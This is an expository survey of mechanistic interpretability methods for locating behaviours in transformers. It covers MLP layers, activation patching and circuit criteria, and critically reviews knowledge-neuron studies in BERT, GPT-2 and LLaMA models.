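# Locating behaviours in transformers: MLP layers, circuits, neurons and sparse features

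## What it means to locate a behaviour in part of a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Many of its results are localisations, claims that a particular part of a network is responsible for a particular behaviour. The main parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, are attention heads and MLP layers (also called feed-forward layers or FFNs). Research since about 2020 has linked the recall of facts to the MLP layers, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as a typical explanation in terms of coarse parts. On this account, when a model continues "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the MLP layers supply the city.

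The claim that a fact is located in certain layers could mean that their weights store the fact, that the layers help produce the answer, or only that altering them can change the answer. It could also refer to a block of a few hundred thousand units or to a handful that a researcher has picked out individually. An experiment that supports one of these readings may not bear on the others, so we need to clarify the terms before examining the evidence.

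### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a sum. If $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, then

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

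where $a^{(i)}$ is what the attention heads of layer $i$ add, $m^{(i)}$ is what its MLP layer adds, and $r^{(0)}$ is the vector for the token itself. After the last layer a final matrix turns the sum into logits, one score for each token that could come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so an early layer can act directly on a much later one.

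Attention heads move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs add up. A head at the position of "in" can take part of the stream at "Colosseum" and add a transformed copy of it to the stream at "in". An MLP layer processes each position separately, so factual recall depends on attention heads as well as MLP layers. If an MLP layer at "Colosseum" produces something about Rome, an attention head still has to carry it to the end of the prompt before it can affect the next word.

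The plain MLP layer consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write it, leaving out constant terms, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $K$ and $V$, and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each term of the sum is one neuron, where $k_i$ is the direction the neuron responds to, $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is its activation, and $v_i$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to that activation. The layer's output is therefore a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and only the weights depend on the input. The model that Geva and colleagues studied had 16 such layers of 4,096 neurons each, on a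 stream of 1,024 dimensions. They point out that the two MLP matrices have about $8d^2$ parameters per layer against $4d^2$ for attention, which is two-thirds of the total. Saying that something resides "in the MLP layers" therefore only places it within most of the model.

Current models mostly use a gated version. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed several, of which one, SwiGLU, has become the usual choice; *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that have it, and gives the formula as

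$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(xW_{\text{up}} \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}})\big)\,W_{\text{down}} .$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ is $z$ times the logistic function of $z$, a smooth function similar to ReLU. A neuron in this layer has two input directions, one from $W_{\text{up}}$ and one from $W_{\text{gate}}$. Its activation is the input's dot product with the first, multiplied by the SiLU of its dot product with the second. The neuron still has one output vector, its row of $W_{\text{down}}$. Since the activation can be positive or negative, the same neuron can add its output vector for one input and subtract it for another, which a ReLU neuron in the plain layer cannot do.

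In both versions, "neuron" will mean one coordinate of the hidden vector just before the last matrix (the down-projection). Marks and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any coordinate of any vector inside the model, including the outputs of MLP layers. Arora and colleagues prefer the hidden vector because the nonlinearity acts on each of its coordinates separately, which distinguishes them from the coordinates of other vectors. Elhage and colleagues had earlier argued that the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning, because one could rotate the stream, along with all the matrices that read from or write to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

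Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and a popular hypothesis for why is superposition: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these features. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ of the large model as

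$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

with nearly all the coefficients $f_i(x)$ equal to zero on any given input. The learned directions $v_i$ are the sparse features, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the rewriting misses. A transcoder is a close relative that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's computation, from input to output, through sparse units of the same kind.

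Neurons are part of the model, whereas sparse features come from a dictionary trained afterwards, and the dictionary is an approximation. In the autoencoders of Marks and colleagues, the error term accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. Sharkey and colleagues cite a worse result for GPT-4, whose language modelling fell to the level of a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute when a dictionary of 16 million features was spliced into it.

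How much a localisation narrows things down depends on its grain size, the kind of unit in which it is stated. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five models of up to 4 billion parameters. These models have between 234 components (Gemma 2 2B) and 1,188 (Qwen3-4B) if each attention head and each whole MLP layer counts as one component. They have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, some 300 to 1,000 times as many. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, so 36 of its 1,188 components are MLP layers, and each of those contains 9,728 neurons. Naming one MLP layer of this model picks out one component in over a thousand but still leaves nearly ten thousand neurons to choose from.

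### Ablation and patching

To find out which units matter, researchers change them and see how the output changes. The simplest change is ablation, which replaces a unit's activation with a value that carries less information or none. Three choices of value are common.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It is easy to do but hard to justify, because zero is not a neutral value for most units. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, observe that later parts of a model may rely on a unit's average activation as a kind of constant, and found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

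Mean ablation replaces the unit's activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps information that is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues studied unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John handed a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Every such sentence repeats one name, so averaging over them would have preserved information that helps the model predict the right name. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

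Resample ablation replaces a unit's activation with its activation on a different input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) credits Chan and colleagues with the argument for this method, which is that replacing activations with zeros or averages pushes a model too far from any state that real text would produce. If the model performs worse after such a replacement, this may show only that later layers cannot handle the unnatural value.

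Resampling is a form of activation patching, the general technique of copying activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the technique with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the output of every MLP layer. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one MLP layer's output with the output saved from that layer, let everything downstream compute as usual, and measure how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for each of the other MLP layers.

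The parts that patching finds depend on how the two prompts differ. Patching between the Colosseum and Louvre prompts finds the parts that handle the landmark. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead of the Louvre prompt would find the parts that handle the language, but might miss those that recall the fact. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds the parts that determine which attribute of the landmark the model retrieves. Patching doesn't detect parts that treat both prompts alike, however much the answer depends on them.

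The direction of copying also affects the result. The clean prompt is the one that elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is the other one. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour, while denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore it. If a unit C produces the answer only when A and B both have their clean values, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the answer, and noising only one has no effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) concludes that in redundant networks, denoising can identify activations that are sufficient to restore the answer but not necessary for it.

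### Necessary, sufficient, minimal

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's computation, consisting of some units and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour. The criteria for judging a circuit start with necessity and sufficiency. A set of units is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when everything outside the set is ablated.

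This sense of "sufficient" is stricter than the one used with denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron's output alone restores the answer, because the restored activation already includes the head's contribution. But the neuron is not sufficient in the stricter sense, because if we ablate the head and let the neuron compute its own activation, the circuit no longer produces "Prize". The same caution applies to any experiment in which restoring one MLP layer's output brings back a fact, since the restored vector includes the contribution of every earlier layer.

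Real circuits keep part of a behaviour, so researchers score them. Let $m$ be some measure of success, for instance the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Write $m(M)$ for its average on the full model, $m(C)$ for its average when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for its average with every unit ablated. Marks and colleagues define

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

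If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model scores 1 and the circuit scores 3, faithfulness is 2/3. Faithfulness can exceed 1 because some units make the right answer less likely, and a circuit may leave them out.

Completeness measures whether the circuit has missed anything. Marks and colleagues, and later Arora and colleagues, define it as the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, so the ideal value is 0. Wang and colleagues used a more demanding test. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the circuit without $K$ should score nearly the same as the whole model without $K$. The number of subsets doubles with each unit in the circuit, so in practice they could only test a sample.

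A minimal set is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any one of its units. It need not be the smallest such set, and it need not be the only one. Most circuits in the literature come with no claim of this kind: Heimersheim and Nanda say plainly that they and others usually test whether a collection of components is sufficient and do not try to show that it is the smallest. (Wang and colleagues do use the word "minimality", but for something weaker. They require each unit to make a difference after the removal of some other set of units, which may itself contain a complete working alternative.)

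Li and Subramani add controls and two more criteria. Removing any large set of units does some harm, so they measure necessity by comparing the circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types. They subtract the accuracy left after ablating the circuit from the accuracy left after ablating the random set, then divide by the intact model's accuracy. Specificity measures whether a circuit matters to its own task in particular. They take the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit and subtract the average it loses when they ablate other tasks' circuits. A difference near zero means that the circuit serves tasks in general rather than its own in particular.

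Consistency is how far the same units recur from one example of a task to the next. To measure it, Li and Subramani extract a separate circuit $C_i$ for each of $n$ examples, let $S_P$ be the set of units that appear in at least a share $P$ of them, and average the overlap:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|} .$$

A circuit can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. In one set of experiments, circuits of whole components were mostly consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were the reverse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining several kinds of evidence before accepting a circuit, such as evidence that patching it restores the behaviour, that ablating it destroys the behaviour, and that the same effect appears on examples not used to find it.

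### Storage, use and control

Even a circuit that met every criterion would leave open what exactly the researcher had located.

Storage refers to what the weights contain. The association between the Colosseum and Rome must be somewhere in the trained parameters, since the prompt doesn't contain it, and it is there whether or not anybody asks about the Colosseum. Use depends on the activations, and locating it means finding which units carry information that the answer depends on for a given prompt. Control refers to the effects an experimenter can produce by changing either activations or weights.

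One of the three can easily be true of a component without the others. The head in the Nobel example is necessary, so the model uses it, but it only copies a word from one position to the next, and its weights store nothing about prizes. Control is even less closely tied to storage. If the residual stream at the last position after the last layer is replaced with the stream from the Louvre run, the model will always output "Paris", because the logits at that position depend on nothing else. Yet the stream stores no fact about Paris or Rome, since it is only a sum of what other parts have added.

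Ablation and patching therefore mainly test where a model uses a fact. They show that the fact passes through a layer on its way to the output, but by themselves they cannot show that it is stored in that layer's weights. Editing the weights and seeing the answer change shows only that those weights can control the answer, since the new association might override an old one stored elsewhere. Li and Subramani, citing Hase and colleagues (2023), note that finding where a model causally depends on something does not translate straightforwardly into knowing where to edit it.

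### Eight units, two mechanisms

A sound result about a group of units can leave questions open, as a small example shows. It extends a case from Wang and colleagues, in which a model has two identical circuits in parallel and either is enough on its own. The model here has eight units, A to H. It gives the right answer if A and B are both on, or if C and D are both on. Units E to H do nothing. On the clean prompt, A, B, C and D are all on, and ablating a unit turns it off.

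Ablating all eight units together removes the answer, and keeping only these units preserves it, so the group is necessary and sufficient. But no single unit is necessary. Ablating A alone changes nothing, because C and D still work, and the same is true of every other unit. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't recover the answer either, because B stays off. Testing the units one at a time, whether by ablation or denoising, would therefore reveal no sign of the mechanism.

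Eight units have only 256 subsets, so it is possible to check them all. A subset is sufficient if it contains A and B, or C and D, and 112 of them do. Of these, only {A, B} and {C, D} are minimal.

| Units in the subset | Number of subsets | Sufficient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 28 | 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 56 | 12 | 21% |
| 4 | 70 | 29 | 41% |
| 5 | 56 | 36 | 64% |
| 6 | 28 | 24 | 86% |
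| 7 or 8 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Sufficiency gets cheap as groups grow. Someone who picks four units at random has a 41% chance of hitting a sufficient set, and with seven units the test cannot fail. So the news that a certain group of four passes is weak evidence that its members were well chosen, unless one also knows how often other groups of four pass. (The percentages are peculiar to this example, where half the units matter. In a real model the share could be far lower or higher, which is a reason for measuring it.)

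The criteria also give different results here. {A, B} has a faithfulness of 1, but so does everything outside it, whereas the units outside a complete circuit would score 0. {A, B} is therefore sufficient to produce the answer but contains only half of the units the model has for producing it. {A, B, C, D} is faithful and complete, and it passes the minimality test of Wang and colleagues because, for example, A matters once C and D are removed. It still has two units too many to be minimal in the sense defined above. Eighty of the 256 subsets are both necessary and sufficient, but neither of the two minimal sets is among them, because removing one pair leaves the other able to produce the answer. Ablating A and C would block the answer, although those two units could not produce it on their own.

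Redundancy of this sort also occurs in real models. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that take over a task when the heads that normally perform it are knocked out. How often real models contain several minimal sets for one behaviour is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because checking every subset quickly becomes impractical. The 36 MLP layers of Qwen3-4B alone have about 69 billion subsets.

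The result for the whole group was true, and more testing would not have overturned it. But it would have been just as true if A alone had produced the answer, if the answer had needed all eight units, or if any three of them had been enough. Similarly, finding that the MLP layers as a block are necessary for factual recall, or even sufficient for it, shows that they play some role but is compatible with almost any mechanism inside the block.

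## Recording and suppressing single neurons: feed-forward memories and knowledge neurons

The idea that MLP layers store facts comes largely from studies of single neurons. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers recorded which texts activated a given neuron, looked at which words the neuron made more likely, and then switched neurons off to see whether the model lost a fact. The models they studied were small by today's standards, and later work has disputed many of their conclusions.

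### Keys and values

In the formula for the plain MLP layer, each neuron has an input direction $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$. Geva and colleagues called these a key and a value because the formula closely resembles an older design, the key-value memory. A key-value memory compares an input vector with each key, passes the scores through a softmax to get positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the corresponding values. An MLP layer does the same calculation without that normalisation.

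The resemblance is purely algebraic and holds even for a layer with random weights, so it is not evidence of what a trained layer contains. To find out, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of their model's 65,536 keys, ten from each layer. For each key, they computed the neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the training set (for "I love dogs", the prefixes are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activation. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

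The annotators found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. The patterns covered 65 to 80% of the prefixes. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one key in these layers responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards, and one key in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

Geva and colleagues multiplied each value $v_i$ by the model's output matrix to get a score for every word in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-scoring word was the one that had followed the corresponding key's top prefix. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the match rate rose, peaking at 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. The researchers also picked out the 100 values that most strongly favoured their top word. For 46 of these, at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes continued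 with that word. One value's top word was "part", and 92% of its key's top prefixes continued that way, as in "owing in large part". Most of the examples they print complete familiar phrases like this one, and none names a capital or a birthplace.

A layer's output also depends on many neurons at once. A typical input activated 10 to 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron in it.

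Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked more closely at the values. Let $m_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ and $e_w$ the output vector of word $w$. If we read a prediction directly off the residual stream, adding $m_i v_i$ to the stream multiplies the unnormalised probability of $w$ by

$$\exp(m_i \, e_w \cdot v_i).$$

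The product $e_w \cdot v_i$ does not depend on the input, so each neuron has a fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary. The input determines only the size of the neuron's effect and, if the activation can be negative, its direction.

Annotators examined the 30 top-ranked words for each of 160 values from the earlier model and 120 from GPT-2. They also examined random vectors with the same mean and spread, to check how often people see concepts in noise. In the earlier model they could tie 55.1% of the top words to some concept, against 22.7% for the random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37% and 16%. One GPT-2 value, for example, ranked "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top. Values with a recognisable concept occurred in every layer, including the lower ones, where values had failed to predict the next word. The concepts found in random vectors are also a reason for caution about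 the labelled keys. The only stated comparison for the keys was with randomly drawn sentences, which would rarely share a pattern, whereas the sentences furthest along an arbitrary direction might well share one.

In the 2022 study, the researchers also gave more weight to just ten value vectors in GPT-2, which reduced the toxicity of its text by almost half. In the terms of the previous section, this is evidence of control over a general tendency of the text rather than over a fact.

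### Why a text pattern is not a stored fact

Suppose a neuron activates strongly whenever a text is about to name the capital of Ireland. Its value vector might raise the score of "Dublin". It might raise the scores of all city names, while other parts of the model determine which one is output. Or the neuron might merely respond to "Dublin" after an earlier layer has put it into the residual stream. A recording of the neuron's activation looks the same in all three cases. Examining the value vector helps distinguish them, but it does not show whether the answer would have changed without the neuron.

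A neuron can look important in recordings even when suppressing it has little effect. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes a neuron in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small that activates strongly on 11.3% of tokens and reliably indicates that a certain group of other neurons is active. Recordings alone might suggest that it switches the group on, but setting it to zero changes the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, by less than 0.1%. Balogh compares the neuron to a vote counter, whose removal does not change the election result.

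The same gap appears when a language model, rather than a graduate student, describes the neurons. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested such descriptions and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little or no causal effect. We therefore need interventions to test whether a neuron that responds to a pattern also causes the model's behaviour.

### How the knowledge-neuron method works

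In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neuron" for a neuron that expresses a particular fact. They worked with BERT, an early model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and turned it into a prompt with the last item missing: "The capital of Ireland is __". Their data came from ParaRel, a collection of such facts with several wordings for each relation. After dropping relations with fewer than four wordings, they had 27,738 facts in 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 wordings per relation.

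The next step was to score every neuron at the position of the blank. Let $P_x(\hat w)$ be the probability of the right answer on prompt $x$ when the experimenter holds neuron $w$ at the value $\hat w$, and let $\bar w$ be the neuron's normal activation. The score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_{0}^{1} \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha .$$

This applies integrated gradients, a general method for dividing a network's output among its inputs or internal units. The derivative measures how much the probability would change if the activation changed very slightly. At the normal activation, it can be close to zero even for an important neuron, because the probability has levelled off near its maximum. The method therefore averages the derivative over activations from zero to the normal value. Dai and colleagues approximated this average with 20 steps.

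As written, the formula varies one neuron while the rest of the model computes as usual, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus the integral equals $P_x(\bar w) - P_x(0)$, the probability lost by setting that neuron to zero. The score is therefore the result of a zero ablation, and it misses redundancy in the same way. In the eight-unit model, where A and B together or C and D together are enough for the answer, every unit would score zero.

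The actual calculation probably scaled many neurons up together, because it took 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which is far too fast for treating 36,864 neurons one at a time. This changes what the scores mean. Suppose units A to D of the small model have continuous activations $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and the strength of the answer is $ab + cd - abcd$, which is 1 whenever either pair is fully on. If all four activations rise together from 0 to 1, the derivative with respect to $a$ at the point $\alpha$ is $\alpha - \alpha^3$, and its integral is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$. The other three units get the same score. Scaling the units together finds all four that matter, but the equal scores don't show that the units form two pairs, each of which is a minimal set.

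For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. Some of these would respond to the prompt's grammar or vocabulary rather than to the fact. To remove them, the researchers kept only neurons that recurred in more than a certain share of the different wordings of the same fact. They started at 70% and, for each relation, adjusted the share in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

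The final average was 4.13 neurons per fact. The procedure would have produced a number in that range whatever BERT was like inside, so the average does not show that a fact occupies about four neurons. The filter also makes agreement across paraphrases a condition for being a knowledge neuron, so that agreement is not evidence that facts have stable locations.

### What suppression and editing did in BERT

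Dai and colleagues then altered the neurons they had found. In most tests, they compared these neurons with others chosen for high activation, using the same threshold and filter. In the editing test, they compared them with random neurons.

| Test in BERT | Knowledge neurons | Comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activation set to zero: change in probability of the right answer | −29.03% | −1.47% |
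| Activation doubled: change in probability of the right answer | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on web text naming both items of the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on web text naming only the first item | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Value vectors rewritten: model gives a different answer | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| Value vectors rewritten: model gives the intended new answer | 34.4% | 0.0% |

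The first two rows improve on recordings, since changing a handful of neurons out of 36,864 shifted the probability of the answer in the expected direction. The percentages are relative, however, so a 29% drop would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, and the right answer may still be the most likely one. On average, then, the neurons contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it.

The comparison group is also a weak baseline. Its neurons were chosen for high activation, and such neurons are active on almost every input. Two facts from different relations shared 1.92 of them on average, compared with 0.09 knowledge neurons. Neurons this general are unlikely to affect the choice of a particular city.

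The recordings on web text are consistent with neurons that represent individual facts, but also with less interesting explanations. For the capital of Ireland, the neurons were most active on sentences that call Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", and least active on sentences that mention both places without the relation, such as one about enjoying a "Dublin experience". A neuron that responded to the phrase "capital and largest city" would show the same contrast. Two facts with the same relation also shared 1.23 neurons on average, so some of the neurons the method finds are tied to the relation rather than to any one fact.

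To edit a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the vector for the old answer from each chosen neuron's value vector and added eight times the vector for the new answer. This produced the new answer about a third of the time, but never did so when they edited random neurons instead. But a value vector affects the output in proportion to its neuron's activation, and a random neuron may be almost inactive on the prompt. The comparison therefore shows that the chosen neurons were active and had a path to the output, but not that they had stored the old answer.

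The most specific effect came from erasing whole relations. Dai and colleagues zeroed the value vectors of the 20 knowledge neurons that recurred most often among the facts of one relation. Perplexity on the erased relation rose by 36.7% for country of citizenship and by 106.6% to 141.2% for place of birth, occupation and place of work. On other relations it rose by 1.1% to 10.1%. This is good evidence that some neurons matter much more to one kind of question than to others. However, the experiment covered four relations, and each relation includes hundreds or thousands of separate facts. They presented the edits and erasures as a proof of concept.

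### Applying the method to grammar

If the method finds where facts are stored, it should presumably behave differently when there is no fact to find. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested this by running it on English grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They hid the determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those"), just as Dai and colleagues had hidden the name of a city, and kept the same 20% threshold and filter.

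In BERT, the search found two neurons. It identified one, in layer 9 (counting from zero), for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It identified the other, in layer 10, for most of the singular combinations and no plural ones. Setting the plural neuron to zero made most singular modifiers more likely and plural modifiers less likely, including words such as "two", "both" and "several" that were not used in the search. By the standards of the earlier work, this is a clean localisation of grammatical number.

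It also lowered the probability of "scattered", a word that often comes before a plural noun but doesn't require one (as in "scattered rioting"). Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

The intervention had little effect on BERT's choices. On the sentences Niu and colleagues had used to find the neurons, BERT preferred the right determiner in 100% of cases before the intervention and 94.8% after it. In three related sets of sentences, the drop was between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. For facts, they cite measurements by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the data.

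Grammar and facts were also localised to a similar degree. One measure of this is the share of prompts in which a neuron must recur for the filter to leave between two and five neurons. This share averaged between 62 and 78% for six sets of determiner sentences, and between 52 and 81% for six factual relations. The neurons for both were concentrated in the top layers. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

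Part of their argument concerns what should count as knowing a fact. Anyone who knows that Ottawa is Canada's capital also knows which country Ottawa is the capital of, so an edit that replaced the fact should change both answers. Niu and colleagues tested this with rank-one editing, a more effective way of rewriting MLP weights than changing knowledge neurons. After they edited GPT-2 XL to name Rome as the capital of Canada, it did so, but it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Across larger sets of facts, the edits worked on 96 to 100% of the prompts they targeted, but much less often on reversed or synonymous prompts.

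The grammar results show that a successful search for knowledge neurons is no evidence of anything peculiar to facts, since the search succeeds just as well for "these" and "those". They do not show that facts are absent from the weights, which could store both facts and habits of grammar, with a similar mechanism producing both. The failed reversals are also ambiguous. The edit may have changed only a preference for certain words, or the model may have learned the two directions separately and the edit reached only one of them. Either way, the edit did not replace everything the model had learned about Canada's capital.

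### Several sets of neurons for one fact

Two lines of work found that the neurons behind a fact are less unique than the original method assumes. The first concerns redundancy on a single prompt. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports that distinct sets of neurons can store the same fact, and that the model needs at least one set to be active. It calls them degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that can do the same job. Each set may also help to store other facts, so the sets are not just spare copies.

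The pairs {A, B} and {C, D} in the small model are in this situation, which makes a search difficult. The paper's procedure first suppresses neurons one at a time and notes those whose removal does *not* lower the probability of the answer by much. An irrelevant neuron would pass this step as easily as a redundant one, so evidence of degeneracy has to come from suppressing candidates together. The procedure only has to test combinations of the few neurons that attribution has already selected, but it would miss a redundant set that attribution missed. A later paper, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), extends the study of degenerate neurons to large language models.

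The other complication is that the neurons can change with the wording of the question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, found knowledge neurons separately for each of $k$ paraphrases of a fact, giving sets $N_1, \dots, N_k$, and measured how far the sets agreed:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons that belong to more than one of } N_1, \dots, N_k}{|N_1 \cup \dots \cup N_k|}.$$

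This favours the original idea, since a neuron counts as shared even if it appears for only two of the paraphrases. Chen and colleagues then set a cut-off below which they called a fact inconsistent. They used three attribution methods so that the result would not depend on just one. All three methods classed 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B.

Those shares depend on the cut-off, so the scores are more informative. In LLaMA3-8B, the inconsistent facts had an average score of 0.03. The facts that passed as consistent averaged between 0.16 and 0.19, so more than four-fifths of their neurons were found for only one wording.

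Attribution is noisy, and noise alone could make the sets disagree. The researchers ran erasure experiments that help rule out noise as the full explanation. They set the weights of the neurons found for one wording to zero and measured the effect on that wording and its paraphrases.

| Facts in LLaMA3-8B | Neurons erased | Effect on the original wording | Effect on paraphrases | Rise in perplexity |
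|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those of one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | Those of one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those of all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 105% |

Erasing the neurons of the inconsistent facts affected the original wording slightly more than erasing those of the consistent facts did, which suggests that they were not mere noise. The paraphrases were hardly affected. Erasing the neurons of all wordings together did affect the paraphrases, but it also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text, so the larger set evidently included much that the model needs for other purposes. Even on the original wording, the scores stayed around a third.

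Chen and colleagues suggest that attention selects which neurons the model uses to answer a given question. When they weakened the strongest attention scores on a prompt, the activations of that prompt's knowledge neurons fell, while those of random neurons and of neurons for other wordings changed little. If so, a list of neurons explains at most part of how the model answers.

The paraphrase filter that Dai and colleagues used on BERT would have removed most neurons of this kind. They assumed that a neuron which appears for one wording and not for another must be responding to something other than the fact. If the model can reach the same fact by different routes, the filter discards some of the neurons that help it do so.

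### Later tests in GPT-style models

The strongest suppression results come from models larger than BERT. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) studies questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" The model has to recall that General Motors makes the car and then who chairs General Motors. The experimenters used simple questions about each fact alone to find its neurons, then altered those neurons while the model answered the combined question.

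Setting the neurons of both facts to zero turned 77% of previously right answers wrong in Mistral-7B, 64% in LLaMA2-7B and 92% in LLaMA3-8B. Zeroing the same number of random neurons turned 9%, 26% and 4% wrong. Increasing the activations of the facts' neurons corrected 31 to 38% of previously wrong answers, against 1 to 18% for random neurons. The study assumes that a fact keeps the same neurons in every context, which Chen and colleagues dispute. But here the neurons did affect answers in a context other than the one in which the experimenters had found them.

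The comparison with random neurons does not show that the neurons are specific to one fact. The method may pick out neurons that the model needs to answer any question, in which case suppressing the neurons found for a different fact might have done nearly as much damage. One could test this by suppressing neurons found for unrelated facts and checking whether the model still answers correctly.

Balogh found something close to this in GPT-2 Small. He applied the attribution method to the last MLP layer, on 20 prompts about different facts, and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. He had separately identified 27 neurons in this layer that are active in very general circumstances, such as when the next word is hard to predict. Several of them push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and". On average, each top 20 contained 7.3 of these 27 neurons, compared with 0.18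 expected by chance. Eight of them appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, whether the answer was a city, a planet or a chemical symbol.

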